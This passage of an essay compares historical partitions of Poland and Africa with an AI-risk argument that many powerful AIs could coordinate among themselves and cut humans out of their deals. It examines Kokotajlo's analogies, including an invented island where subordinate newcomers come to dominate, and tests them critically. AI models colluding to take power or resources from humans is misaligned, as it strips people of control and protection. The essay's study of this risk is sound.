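# How great powers agreed to divide other peoples' lands, and what this suggests about digital minds

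## What is a partition agreement, and why does it come up in arguments about digital minds?

A partition agreement is a deal in which two or more strong parties divide the territory of a people or state without its free consent. The strong parties are usually great powers, meaning states strong enough that other strong states must take their wishes into account. European governments made such deals from the eighteenth century into the twentieth. Some writers on artificial intelligence now cite them because they bear on whether humans will be safe among many powerful AI systems if those systems one day keep the peace with one another.

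The best-known victim in Europe was the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, one of the continent's largest states. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided all of it among themselves in three steps between 1772 and 1795. Poland did not become independent again until 1918.

Africa is the larger case. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen governments, nearly all of them European, agreed on rules for claiming African territory. No African ruler took part. By 1914 European states held almost the whole continent and had settled most of its borders by treaty with one another.

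### What makes an agreement a partition

The powers that partition a land are rivals. Each has reason to fear the others' growth, and they could plausibly go to war with one another. Yet they agree through bargaining on what each will take. The land's owners cannot refuse the terms or meaningfully change them.

Conquest by a single power differs from partition because it involves no bargain between powers. When Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC and took its land, it had no equal to negotiate with. The result may be just as bad for the victim, but a state attacked by one great power can seek help from that power's rivals, while in a partition the likely helpers are taking shares of the land themselves.

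A peace treaty can also transfer land against the owner's wishes, but the loser often bargains over it. France gave up Alsace and part of Lorraine to Germany in 1871, after losing a war. The French negotiator, Adolphe Thiers, kept the fortress town of Belfort in exchange for letting German troops parade through Paris. Thiers had something to trade because both sides knew France could still refuse and fight on, though it would have suffered terribly.

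A signature on a treaty is poor evidence that the land's owners had a say. The Polish parliament ratified the first partition of Poland with foreign armies in the country, and many African rulers put their marks on treaties. A better test is what would have happened if they had refused. The Munich agreement of 1938 is a borderline case. Britain, France and Italy agreed that Germany should have the Czechoslovak borderlands, while Czechoslovak envoys waited in a hotel. Czechoslovakia was completely excluded from the decision, but Britain and France took no land for themselves, so the agreement looks more like a forced gift to one power than a division among several.

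### The vocabulary of the dividing powers

Diplomats defended partitions by appealing to the balance of power. The phrase can mean either a distribution of strength in which no state can dominate all the others or the policy of maintaining that distribution. The policy led to the rule of compensation, which held that when one power gained territory, its rivals should gain something of similar worth.

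Suppose three great powers have a strength of 10 each, and a weaker neighbour has 6. If one power takes the whole neighbour, it has 16 against 10 and 10, and the other two have reason to go to war to stop it. If each takes a third, all three have 12, so they remain equal, but the neighbour is gone. They would also have remained equal, at 10 each, if they had left the neighbour alone. A concern for balance therefore rules out letting one power take everything, but it gives them no reason by itself to spare the weak state rather than divide it equally. Anyone relying on a balance of power for protection needs the strong to have some further reason to spare them.

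Powers can divide a land without annexing it. A sphere of influence is an area that other powers agree to leave to one power, whether or not that power governs it. In 1907 Britain and Russia, rivals in Asia for most of a century, agreed on a Russian sphere in northern Persia and a British one in the south-east, with a neutral zone between them. They did not consult the Persian government. Persia kept its shah and its parliament, but it could no longer count on using one empire's rivalry with the other to protect itself.

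The term "digital mind" comes from philosophy and AI research. It means an AI system or an emulated brain (a working copy of a brain in software) that has its own goals and possibly interests that matter morally. Some authors use the term more narrowly. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, for instance, defines digital minds as conscious agents whose lives can contain different amounts of well-being. Consciousness matters a great deal to the question of what humans would owe such minds, but less to partition, since a system with no inner life could still pursue goals, strike bargains and take things.

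Digital minds could also receive resources because they deserve them. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) considered minds that might have "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence", partly because mass-produced minds could collectively gain vast benefits from those resources. They warned that many human moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for such beings. The argument from partition is separate from this question of fair shares, because it concerns what the strong would do whether or not it was fair.

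### The dispute

The economist Robin Hanson offered the hopeful side of the argument. He suggested that humans could prosper beside far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves using the same law that protected human property.

In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI risk, disputed this in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. Dai thinks it likely that AIs will coordinate with each other much more easily than humans can, and on a larger scale. For example, two AIs that each act on a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much the AI wants them) could merge by combining their functions and carry on as one agent. AIs able to do this would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves, let alone the same laws that protect humans. Dai concluded that, to the extent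 that AIs are likely to have this ability, working to carry today's legal institutions into the AI era would probably be futile.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for forecasting AI development, replied under the post the same year. He agreed with Dai and offered a series of historical analogies, each from the point of view of the side that coordinates less well.

The series begins with a tiger that attacks the smallest member of a band of hunter-gatherers. The rest of the band turns on the tiger, although the victim is already dead and they are risking their own lives for no visible gain. Next, a tribe of hunter-gatherers destroys a farming village so thoroughly that too few warriors are left to chase them. Neighbouring villages come after the tribe anyway, joined by professional soldiers on horseback. Thousands of farmers have worked together for years to make this expedition possible.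 The tiger and the tribe each judged the strength in front of them correctly, but didn't know what response their opponents could organise.

Kokotajlo wrote that it must have been interesting for colonized peoples to see the Europeans constantly at war with each other and yet able to divide up Africa, Asia and South America "more or less peacefully". The reply cites the Opium Wars, in which Britain, joined by France in the second, forced China to open its ports, and the Boxer Rebellion of 1900, when troops of eight powers marched on Peking. Kokotajlo then imagines a "Hansonian prophet" in a Native American tribe, who assures the tribe that whatever laws keep the peace among the European nations will benefit the tribe too. The tribe will "register as a nation", make treaties and alliances, and trust the European balance of power to protect it. Kokotajlo concludes that the prophet "would have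 been disastrously wrong".

The reply ends with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the thinking humans can do. If there are several AGIs, Kokotajlo expects "something similar" to happen to humans. He predicts people will protest that these systems have different designs, objectives and owners, and that their makers even told them to compete. Even if the systems really are competing or fighting, he expects them to find a way "to cut us out of whatever deal they reach", as European powers so often did to their native allies.

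This is a few paragraphs in a comment thread, and its historical claims come without supporting arguments. Some of the history fits better than the rest. China shows that rivals can act together, but the powers never carved it up as they did Africa. They took ports, payments and spheres of influence, and a Chinese state survived. Their cooperation also didn't last. Russia and Japan both had troops in the force that entered Peking in August 1900, but by February 1904 they were at war over Manchuria and Korea.

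Africa is the clearest case of powers dividing land without fighting each other, but it does not fit the picture of Europeans constantly at war. No two of Europe's great powers fought each other between 1871 and 1914, when the scramble for Africa took place. Poland, which the reply leaves out, would have been a better example. Prussia and Austria had fought three wars over the province of Silesia, and the last ended only nine years before they joined in the first partition of Poland.

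North America is an awkward setting for the prophet. Britain, France and Spain fought over the continent for much of the eighteenth century, and most Native nations in what is now the United States lost their land after 1783, to a single state. The Cherokee did nearly what the prophet advises. They signed treaties and, in 1827, adopted a written constitution. In 1832 the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but the federal government still drove most of the Cherokee out in 1838. Their case supports Kokotajlo's warning about trusting the laws of the strong. It is not evidence that agreement among rivals did the damage, because by then no rival powers were involved.

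The exchange that followed was more tentative. Another commenter pointed out that all of these groups could coordinate against less coordinated ones but could not reach peace among themselves. The commenter suggested that better-coordinated groups may also face harder coordination problems, because their world is bigger and more complicated, and that the same might be true of AIs. Kokotajlo wondered whether the conflicts that remain at least become milder. Hunter-gatherers often killed all the men of a defeated tribe, while modern states have rules about how to treat an enemy's citizens. A war between AIs might consist of manoeuvres, propaganda and hacking, with the "checkmated" side giving in quickly and keeping some smaller influence over the future. Kokotajlo called this "just spitballing" and expressed much less confidence in it than in the main trend. If this is right, it offers humans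 little comfort, because the milder rules Kokotajlo describes would apply between the warring AIs.

Kokotajlo stood by the analogy in 2022, when he again quoted the passage, which he had written three years earlier, in a forum discussion titled *Linkpost: Robin Hanson—Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*. By then he had added that humans had ganged up on horses in much the same way. An objector in the discussion accepted that AIs would become powerful but doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. The objector wrote that horses are terrible at coordination, and that they did not build humans or bring them into a horse society where each human started out serving a particular horse.

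Kokotajlo answered with a thought experiment about an invented island, Atlantis, which has the technology of the ancient Greeks, huge deposits of oil, coal and gold, and coastal cliffs that no fleet can assault. European explorers find it in 1500. They are too weak to conquer it, so they enter on the islanders' terms, as traders, craftsmen, servants and slaves. The islanders' religion lets them use European machines but forbids them to learn a European language or to understand how the machines work. This ban represents the idea that humans can't keep up with AI however hard they try. By 1800 Europeans outnumber the natives a hundred to one and run almost the whole economy. Kokotajlo finds it "super implausible" that the natives would still be in control and unharmed, even though the change was gradual and the Europeans began as servants.

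The story is a fair answer to the point about service, because it shows how a group that starts out subordinate in someone else's society can still come to dominate it. It is a weaker answer to the objector's main doubt, which is whether the members of such a group would side with each other rather than with their various employers. The Europeans of Atlantis are one group from the start, set apart from the natives by language and law, and the story doesn't explain their loyalty to each other.

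### What has to be tested

The argument from partition to digital minds depends on two claims, and either could fail while the other held.

The argument depends on the historical claim that agreements among strong powers harmed the peoples they excluded. The powers that took land from Poland and the African states had agreed on how to divide it, but this does not establish that the agreements caused the loss. The harm an agreement did is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Without an agreement, one great power might have taken everything, or rivals might have ruined the land by fighting over it. They might also have held each other off and left the owners in place. Anyone making the argument also has to explain why some agreements among great powers kept a weak state in existence.

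The other claim is that digital minds would stand to humans roughly as the dividing powers stood to Poland or to the peoples of Africa. For that to be true, the digital minds would have to be separate parties with conflicting aims who could still agree on shares and keep to the agreement. Humans would have to be unable to refuse the terms, and have nothing that any of the AIs needed enough to side with them. Humans also start with an advantage that no excluded people in the historical cases had, because they build the AIs and decide, at least at first, what the AIs are for. Kokotajlo grants that this is "a huge advantage", but only if people manage to give AIs the right goals, or to limit what AIs can do, before it runs out.

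## How did three rival monarchies divide Poland without fighting each other?

In the winter of 1770–71 Austria and Russia were close to war over the lower Danube, where Russian armies had just beaten the Ottoman Empire. Poland had little to do with the quarrel. By the end of 1772 the two powers had settled it and, together with Prussia, had taken almost a third of Poland. The three courts distrusted one another before, during and after the negotiations, which makes Poland a good case for studying what rivals need in order to agree on dividing someone else's land.

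### Why war was close

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth was larger than France, but its government barely worked. Nobles elected the king. Any single deputy in the parliament, the Sejm, could use the liberum veto to end the session and cancel everything it had passed. No Sejm completed its business between 1736 and 1763.

Poland's neighbours wanted it to stay weak. Kordel (2017), in *The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth in Alliance Treaties*, follows a series of treaties, beginning in 1726, through which Austria tried to replace Prussia as Russia's partner in Polish affairs. In 1764 Russia and Prussia promised each other to preserve the veto. The three courts had therefore been making agreements about Poland for decades before they agreed to divide it.

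Russia had the most influence in Poland. In 1764 Empress Catherine II secured the Polish throne for Stanisław August Poniatowski, a former lover, with the Russian army close by during the election. Polish nobles who opposed Russian control formed an armed league, the Confederation of Bar, in 1768, and the Ottoman Empire declared war on Russia the same year. Although the confederates were fighting for Poland's independence, they and their French backers offered the Ottomans two Polish provinces, Podolia and Volhynia, in return for armed support.

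The Ottomans lost badly, and Russian troops occupied Moldavia and Wallachia, two Ottoman principalities on Austria's south-eastern border. Austria began to consider war with Russia, and in July 1771 it signed a secret agreement to help the Ottomans. Prussia had been Russia's ally since 1764, so an Austrian attack would probably have drawn Prussia in on Russia's side. Its king, Frederick II, did not want to fight. The Seven Years' War, which ended in 1763, had drained the Prussian army and treasury, and victory would only have made Russia stronger.

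### From Prince Henry's visit to the treaty

Frederick had already tried out the idea of a division in 1769. *The First Partition of Poland and the Issue of the European Balance* (Schvéd, 2021) describes a Prussian plan from that year in which Austria and Prussia would help Russia against the Ottomans. Austria would receive Galicia, in southern Poland, and the city of Lemberg (now Lviv). Prussia would get Ermland, a Polish territory almost surrounded by East Prussia, and a protectorate over the port of Danzig (Gdańsk). Russia could choose a piece of Poland to cover the costs of its war. Nothing came of the plan at the time.

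Austria was the first to take land. In 1769 its troops marched into Spisz, a group of towns that a Hungarian king had pawned to Poland in the fifteenth century. According to Schvéd, Stanisław August invited the troops, to weaken the Bar confederates. Joseph II, who ruled Austria jointly with his mother, Maria Theresa, decided to keep the towns, and in 1770 the troops occupied neighboring Polish districts too. Frederick and Joseph met twice during these years, although their states were bitter enemies. At the second meeting, in September 1770, Frederick openly argued for partition.

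That winter Frederick's brother, Prince Henry, stayed at the Russian court in Saint Petersburg. Catherine and her adviser General Ivan Chernyshev suggested to him that Prussia might also take some Polish land, such as Ermland, since Austria had already done so. When Henry passed this on, Frederick proposed that all three powers take territory along Poland's borders. Austria would get the largest share, because Russia's victories had weakened Austria's position most.

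Frederick's plan used compensation to settle a dispute in which Poland had no part. Russia had upset the balance of power by winning land from the Ottomans. It would give up Moldavia and Wallachia and take Polish land instead. Austria would gain territory and no longer have a Russian army on its south-eastern border. Prussia would also gain territory, although it had lost nothing.

Frederick rejected two other plans. France suggested that Austria should receive part of Silesia, the rich province he had taken from it in the 1740s, while Prussia took Ermland and the duchy of Courland. Austria's chief minister, Wenzel Anton von Kaunitz, proposed that Prussia could have Polish land if it returned part of Silesia and the neighbouring county of Glatz. Both plans would have required Frederick to hand back land he already held. Under his own plan, only Russia, of the three powers, had anything to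 give up, and its conquests on the Danube were recent and its control over Poland had never been formal. The land would come from Poland, which had no part in the negotiations, and this made a division much easier to agree on.

In February 1772 Russia and Prussia signed a convention in Saint Petersburg fixing their own shares of Poland. Austria then accepted the principle of partition within days. Maria Theresa explained why in a letter printed in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The Division of Poland, 1772, 1793, 1795*. She wrote that Austria had famine and disease at home, that neither France nor England would help, and that it risked having to fight Russia and Prussia alone. She called the partition a blot on her reign.

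Her regret may have been sincere, but not everyone in the Austrian government shared it. Joseph had pushed for partition, and Kaunitz thought Austria's share was ample. Still, the letter shows how the February convention put pressure on a reluctant party. Once Russia and Prussia had agreed, Austria had to choose between taking a share of Poland and risking having to face both of them alone.

Troops of all three powers entered their agreed districts in early August 1772. On 5 August their representatives signed the treaty that set out the shares, and the three governments ratified it on 22 September.

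The three powers divided Poland without going to war with each other. Schvéd writes that they did this at the negotiating table and without going to war with Poland either, but the last claim is hard to accept. By 1772, Russian troops had been fighting the Bar confederates for four years, and the fortress at Częstochowa held out until late August of that year. Russia invaded Poland again in 1792, and in 1794 both Russian and Prussian armies fought there.

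### Why such unequal shares could pass as balanced

The powers did not divide the land into equal areas or equal populations.

| Power | Area (km²) | People | People per km² | Main value of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia | 36,000 | 580,000 | 16 | Joined East Prussia to the rest of the kingdom; controlled Poland's river route to the sea |
| Austria | 83,000 | 2,650,000 | 32 | Most of the people; the salt mines of Wieliczka and Bochnia |
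| Russia | 92,000 | 1,300,000 | 14 | A frontier along the Dvina and Dnieper rivers; little economic value |

Together they took about 211,000 km², or 29 per cent of the country, and about a third of its people.

Prussia took the smallest share, with 17 per cent of the land taken and 13 per cent of the people, but its new territory connected East Prussia to Frederick's other provinces, which a strip of Poland had separated. In his memoirs, as the Internet Modern History Sourcebook gives them, Frederick called it one of the most important acquisitions Prussia could make. He could now defend East Prussia and collect "considerable tolls" on the Vistula, which carried all of Poland's trade. Prussia ended up controlling more than 80 per cent of Poland's foreign trade and charged heavy customs duties, so the partition kept costing Poland money long after the new borders were drawn.

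The land Austria received had twice as many inhabitants per square kilometre as Prussia's share, and inhabitants provided taxes and recruits. Austria also gained salt, a valuable source of income for any eighteenth-century government.

Russia took the largest and poorest area. It also gave up something the table doesn't show, since before 1772 it had dominated the whole of Poland alone. Sofka (2001), in *The eighteenth century international system*, describes the partition as a fallback for Catherine, who could not risk a war in central Europe while still fighting the Ottomans. Sofka cites the historian Herbert Kaplan, who went further and judged the partition in some respects a failure for her, since ideally she wanted all of Poland and large gains in the Balkans too. In return, Russia got safety from an Austrian attack, and it finished its Ottoman war in 1774 on very good terms.

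The shares were balanced in the sense that no party thought it worth fighting for a better one. The three courts had no common measure for comparing salt mines with river tolls, and they didn't need one. It helped that they wanted different things. Prussia cared more about closing the gap in its territory than about how many people lived there, so it could be content with a share that Austria would have found insulting. Researchers use formal models of coalitions to study how far this kind of contentment holds a group together. In practice the contentment was incomplete, and both Austria and Prussia pushed their boundaries past the agreed lines in the years after the treaty.

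### How the powers obtained Polish consent

The three powers held the land by the autumn of 1772, but they also wanted King Stanisław August and the Sejm to sign it away. The king put off calling the Sejm and appealed to western Europe for help, but none came. Foreign troops then occupied Warsaw, and the Russian ambassador, Otto von Stackelberg, warned senators that he would have the city destroyed if they refused to cooperate. The senators also faced threats of execution, confiscation and further annexations. Cossacks seized one bishop who had spoken against the partition and brought him to Warsaw.

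The Sejm opened in April 1773. Opponents had disrupted at least 32 of the local assemblies meant to elect its deputies. A little over a hundred deputies came, less than half the usual number, and the foreign powers had bribed at least half of them.

They still had to get round the liberum veto, which allowed a single deputy to end the session. Under Polish law, a Sejm that declared itself a "confederation" took decisions by majority vote, so Adam Poniński, a nobleman in Russian pay, declared one. A deputy named Tadeusz Rejtan tried to stop him. According to tradition, he blocked the doorway, tore open his shirt and asked the others to kill him rather than Poland. Within a few days Rejtan and his handful of supporters had lost. The Sejm handed the negotiations to a committee of thirty, which signed the treaty of cession on 18 September 1773. The full Sejm accepted it on 30 September.

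Poland's neighbours had protected the veto for years, but they set it aside once it could have blocked the partition. The Sejm that approved the partition then confirmed the veto as part of the law in what remained of Poland.

The three powers already had armies in Poland, but they went to great trouble to get a Polish signature, partly because land that a lawful government has ceded is safer to own than land one has merely occupied. A later Polish government would find it harder to reclaim the land, and foreign governments would find it easier to recognise the new ownership. The partners might also challenge each other's claims. The Prussian minister Ewald von Hertzberg, whose own government had shared in the partition, remarked that Russia could show no title to Polotsk, a town it took in 1772. In a letter written after Frederick's death in 1786, Catherine replied that Russia attached no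 importance to outdated titles. But she clearly did care, because she then argued at length that Russia had one, citing medieval dukes, old archives and the direction in which church altars faced.

The powers also wanted promises from the two-thirds of Poland they had not taken. The Sejm approved a trade treaty that favoured Prussia, and it created a Permanent Council, which Russia could manage more easily than a full parliament. Russia guaranteed the new laws, which gave it an excuse to intervene if the Poles changed them. These arrangements were possible only because the powers still treated Poland as a legal state.

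The session did produce one good thing, a commission of national education that many historians regard as Europe's first education ministry.

### The second and third partitions

The first partition persuaded many Poles that their government had to be rebuilt. They got their chance in the late 1780s, when Russia and Austria were again at war with the Ottomans and Russia was also fighting Sweden. A new Sejm opened in October 1788 and met as a confederation from its second day, which this time let reformers avoid the veto.

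The Sejm needed a protector, and Prussia, which was then at odds with both Russia and Austria, offered to be one. In March 1790 Poland and Prussia signed a defensive alliance. This was a reasonable choice for Poland. It had two hostile neighbours and a third that was their rival, and theories of the balance of power would recommend playing one against the others. With this protection, the Sejm adopted the constitution of 3 May 1791, which abolished the liberum veto and made the throne hereditary.

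Prussia's interest in Poland depended on its quarrels with Austria and Russia, and those quarrels ended. Prussia came to terms with Austria in the summer of 1790, and Russia made peace with the Ottomans in January 1792. Prussia had also hoped to gain Danzig and the river town of Thorn (Toruń) from Poland, its new ally, but a Poland with a working government was unlikely to give them up.

Russian troops invaded in May 1792 in support of the Confederation of Targowica, a group of conservative Polish magnates who wanted their old privileges back. Prussia sent no help, arguing that its promise did not cover a constitution adopted after the alliance. The Polish army fought fairly well against a much larger force, until Stanisław August ordered it to stop and joined the Confederation.

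Russia already saw Poland as its protectorate and had little reason to give parts of it away, so it had not invaded in order to divide the country again. Prussia demanded the new partition. It had joined Austria in a war against revolutionary France and had suffered a serious setback at Valmy in September 1792. King Frederick William II, Frederick's nephew, wanted Polish land in return for abandoning Poland and continuing to fight France. Catherine wanted him to keep fighting, so she agreed, and Russia and Prussia signed a treaty on 23 January 1793.

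By now the idea of compensation had stretched a long way, since Prussia was charging Poland for a war against France.

Russia took about 250,000 km² and Prussia about 58,000, including Danzig, Thorn and Poznań. Austria took nothing. It was fighting France, and Russia and Prussia had signed without it. They offered instead to support its old plan to exchange the Austrian Netherlands, roughly modern Belgium, for Bavaria, but the exchange never happened.

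Russia and Prussia again wanted Polish approval. The last Sejm of the Commonwealth met at Grodno, with Russian soldiers present and many deputies bribed. It accepted Russia's demands in July 1793 but held out longer against Prussia's. On the night of 23 September the deputies refused to speak, and the presiding officer eventually ruled that their silence meant consent. The leaders of Targowica, who had invited the Russians in, had not expected to lose any territory.

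Poland was now a small, weak buffer state between rival powers, with about 215,000 km² of land, some four million people, a king without real power and Russian garrisons. In March 1794 Tadeusz Kościuszko, a general who had fought in the American Revolution, led a national rising against the occupiers. Russian and Prussian forces crushed it by November, and the three powers decided to eliminate the Polish state.

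The three monarchies came closest to fighting each other over the third partition. Austria and Prussia both wanted Kraków, which Prussian troops held. In January 1795 Austria and Russia agreed between themselves how to divide the land and secretly promised to act together if Prussia resisted. Prussia was unhappy with the terms but signed on 24 October 1795. Russia took 120,000 km² with 1.2 million people. Prussia took 48,000 km², including Warsaw, with 1 million people. Austria took 47,000 km², including Kraków and Lublin, with 1.2 million people.

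Over the three partitions, Russia took 63 per cent of the Commonwealth's land and 45 per cent of its people. Prussia took 19 per cent of the land and 23 per cent of the people, and Austria took 18 per cent of the land and 32 per cent of the people. The population was divided more evenly than the land, although Russia's share of both was clearly the largest.

No Polish representative signed the final treaty, because Poland no longer had a government. The powers still had Stanisław August abdicate in November 1795. In January 1797 they completed the settlement and promised one another never to use the name of the Kingdom of Poland in their titles. The name was to "remain suppressed as from the present and forever". Each power had to worry that one of the others might one day use it to win Polish support and claim the whole country.

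### How other governments reacted

Most governments did nothing to stop the partition. In 1772 the British government told the three courts that the king was willing to suppose them convinced of the justice of their claims, politely implying that he was not convinced himself. The Russian minister in London reported that the partition had made a bad impression and advised Catherine to publish a justification. Burke, the British politician and writer, saw it as a breach in the political system of Europe. "The Cake of Kings", an engraving reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *The Situation of the Kingdom of Poland in the Year 1773*, shows the monarchs haggling over a map.

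The historian Jerzy Lukowski writes that the first partition alarmed weaker states in a new way, but that many observers thought the Poles had only themselves to blame.

There was one attempt to organise a response. Sofka recounts that in 1773 the French foreign minister, the Duc d'Aiguillon, proposed that France and Britain work together to stop Russia from expanding further. George III liked the idea at first, but the British ministry turned it down. This is not surprising, since France and Britain had fought each other across the world only ten years earlier, but Austria and Prussia had been enemies in the same war and still managed to cooperate. They had land to gain, and they could occupy it by sending soldiers across their own borders. France and Britain would have had to take on three powers, far from home, for a country that could offer them little.

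The Ottoman Empire, and by some accounts Persia, refused to accept the partitions, but this made no practical difference. The Ottomans refused even though Frederick's plan had taken some of the Russian pressure off them.

### Did partition uphold the balance of power?

Whether the first partition upheld the balance of power depends partly on what the balance was for. If its purpose was to keep any one great power from dominating the others, the partition served it reasonably well. Burke's complaint makes sense only if the balance was also supposed to protect the independence of the states within it.

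Schvéd gives the conventional account, in which the cheapest way for a state to expand under the rule of compensation was to agree on shares with its strong neighbours beforehand and so avoid an expensive war. Schvéd concludes that the balance of power could therefore favour stronger and more aggressive states, and treats the first partition of Poland as the best example.

Paul Schroeder, an American historian of European diplomacy, thought the problem lay in the system itself. In *The 19th-Century International System*, Schroeder (1986) argues that great powers in the eighteenth century regularly tried to carve up even one another, and that such attempts were "constitutive and necessary features of the system". On this view, the system had never been protective, so partition did not corrupt it. Schroeder also cites work by the German historian Klaus Zernack showing that the first partition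 in a sense preserved the system. It preserved relations among the great powers by taking land from Poland, which was also part of the system.

In a later book, Schroeder wrote that events in central and eastern Europe fitted all the assumptions of eighteenth-century balance-of-power politics. Sofka calls this misleading and argues that every major power wanted to dominate the others, but settled for less because it lacked the means to fight for more. He calls eighteenth-century diplomats "frustrated Napoleons". Any balance they produced was a side effect, and they abandoned it when they saw a chance to do better.

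The letters and memoirs mostly support Sofka on motives. Frederick wrote about seizing an opportunity and making up for Prussia's past losses, and he was pleased about the tolls. Maria Theresa wrote about the danger of being alone. Neither passage suggests a ruler making sacrifices for Europe's balance of power. However, a king writing his memoirs has reasons to present himself as a clever opportunist.

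But Schroeder's view can hold even if none of the three monarchies valued the balance of power. States can follow a rule because they enforce it on each other, and the three partitions suggest that compensation worked this way. Austria got a large share in 1772, when it was threatening war with Russia and the other two powers wanted to prevent it. In 1793 it was tied down fighting France and could not make trouble over Poland, so it got only a promise. In 1795 it had Russia's support and got Kraków. The rule held when the power seeking compensation could spoil the deal. Poland resisted, but it was never strong enough to make partition more trouble than it was worth to the three monarchies.

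### How long the peace over Poland lasted

Russia, Austria and Prussia never went to war with one another over how to divide Poland. From 1772 until August 1914 they did not fight one another there, except in the Napoleonic years, when France's victories and alliances led to fighting. By 1914, Prussia was part of the German Empire.

The three monarchies did come into conflict over other matters. Austria and Prussia fought over Bavaria in 1778, six years after the first partition, and over the leadership of Germany in 1866. In 1809 Russia, then allied with Napoleon, sent troops into Austrian Galicia. They did little fighting, but Russia took a piece of the province afterwards. The most dangerous dispute over Poland came at the Congress of Vienna, which redrew the map of Europe after Napoleon's defeat. Russia wanted nearly all of Poland, and Prussia wanted Saxony in exchange for its Polish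 losses. In January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty to resist them. The powers then compromised, and Russia ended up with the larger part of the old Commonwealth.

The partitions explain at most part of this peace. Schroeder attributes much of Europe's stability after 1815 to new arrangements among the great powers. But holding Polish land gave the three monarchies a shared problem. The Poles rose repeatedly in the nineteenth century, and a successful rising against one of them would have threatened the other two. When Poles rebelled against Russia in 1863, Prussia agreed to let Russian troops pursue them across its border.

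When the three powers went to war in 1914, Germany and Austria-Hungary fought Russia across Polish territory, and both sides tried to recruit Poles with promises about their country's future. All three monarchies had fallen by the end of 1918. Poland regained its independence and kept it until Germany and the Soviet Union divided the country again in 1939.

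## What did the Berlin Conference decide, and how was Africa then divided?

Three powers divided Poland, and each treaty they signed fixed their shares. Africa's division involved more powers and took far longer, and the Berlin Conference, which most people associate with it, settled very few borders. Diplomats came to Berlin in November 1884 to agree on trade along the Congo River and on how to avoid quarrels over future claims.

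The most urgent dispute was over the mouth of the Congo, the main way into central Africa. In February 1884 Britain had signed a treaty recognising Portugal's claim to it, which angered France, Germany and many British merchants. Meanwhile, King Leopold II of Belgium was acquiring territory upstream through a private body, the International Association of the Congo. *Between law and history* (Craven, 2015) traces the conference to talks that year between the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, and the French foreign minister, Jules Ferry, who both wanted to check British expansion. They chose three subjects for the conference: free trade in the Congo basin, free navigation on the Congo and the Niger, and the formalities for new claims on African coasts.

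### Who attended

Delegates came from Germany, Austria-Hungary, Belgium, Britain, Denmark, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Russia, Spain, Sweden-Norway, the Ottoman Empire and the United States. Six of these states, including Russia and the United States, left without any zone of interest in Africa. Leopold's Association was not one of the fourteen, but some of his allies attended. The record of the closing session in the Chambre des Représentants' *Acte général de la Conférence de Berlin* lists Henry S. Sanford, who had lobbied Washington on Leopold's behalf, as an American delegate. Henry Morton Stanley, the explorer who had collected many of the Association's treaties, was the Americans' technical adviser.

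No African ruler attended. Sultan Barghash of Zanzibar, who ruled islands and ports along the East African coast, asked to send a representative, and the organisers refused. By one account, British anti-slavery campaigners had pressed for the refusal because of Zanzibar's part in the slave trade. Yet the historian Jörg Fisch, whom Craven cites, points out that all the important European states acknowledged Zanzibar's full sovereignty at the time. The conference's treaty also let any "independent Sovereign State" in the eastern part of the free-trade zone decide whether free trade would apply on its territory, so the sultan could reject the rule, at least on paper.

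### What the General Act required

The delegates signed the General Act of the Berlin Conference on 26 February 1885. Most of its 38 articles concern commerce. Articles 1 to 5 let all nations trade in a zone that stretched across the middle of the continent from the Atlantic to the Indian Ocean. Governments in the zone could not grant trade monopolies or tax foreigners more heavily than their own subjects. They also had to let goods in free of import duty, a rule the powers could reconsider after twenty years.

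Under Article 6, the powers with authority in the zone "bind themselves to watch over the preservation of the native tribes", to improve their moral and material condition, and to help suppress slavery. Article 9 closed the Congo basin to the slave trade. These duties did not extend to the rest of Africa, and the inhabitants had no means of enforcing them. The Act let people wronged by officials of a planned river commission complain, but they had to apply first to their own country's consul, and a Congolese villager had none. The powers never set up the commission.

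Articles 34 and 35 dealt with new claims on the coasts. Article 34 required a power that took possession of a stretch of coast, or declared a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories so that they could "make good any claims of their own". Article 35 required a power that occupied a stretch of coast to establish enough authority there to protect existing rights and, where it applied, free trade. This is the rule of effective occupation, under which a colonial claim counts against rivals only if the claimant has established authority in the territory.

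The conference's rule for claiming territory was weaker than its reputation suggests, since it applied only to coasts, most of which Europeans had already claimed. France and Germany wanted it to cover protectorates too, but Britain held large areas through loose agreements with local rulers and did not want to pay for governing them. Britain prevailed, so a power declaring a protectorate only had to notify the other powers. Sybil Crowe, an early historian of the conference whom Craven quotes, thought the rule amounted to little more than a promise to announce an acquisition after making it.

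### Kasson's proposal on consent

On 31 January 1885, while the conference was discussing these rules, the American delegate John Kasson said that international law was moving towards recognising the right of native peoples to decide what happened to them and their inherited land. He added that his government would gladly accept a broader rule that aimed to secure the voluntary consent of people whose country a power took, unless they had provoked the aggression.

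The conference ordered Kasson's remark to be recorded in its proceedings, according to Snow's *The Question of Aborigines in the Law and Practice of Nations* (1919), a study for the US State Department. The final text does not require consent. Kasson also asked what the draft meant by "acquired rights". The presiding officer answered that it covered all rights existing at the time of a new occupation, whether held by individuals or governments. Read literally, this could include the rights of an African farmer or king, but Snow concludes that the delegates did not intend it to.

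British officials had already asked their adviser, Edward Hertslet, whether consent was necessary. He replied in December 1884 that it "would not appear to be necessary on all occasions".

Kasson's position was not entirely disinterested. In April 1884 the United States had become the first country to recognise the Association's flag. The Association based its claim to the Congo on treaties in which, according to Stanley, more than 450 chiefs had freely given up their sovereignty. A rule requiring consent would have strengthened Leopold's title, as long as no one closely examined how his agents had obtained the signatures. The United States signed the General Act but never ratified it.

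Kasson also proposed that no power should fight in the Congo basin, even if it was at war elsewhere. Germany, Britain and Italy supported him, but the French ambassador objected that a state at war uses all the means in its power and would not keep such a promise. In the end the delegates made neutrality optional. Crowe notes that only Leopold's new state chose it, and that Germany violated it in 1914. The powers were reluctant to bind themselves even on a matter that concerned their own safety.

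### When the borders appeared

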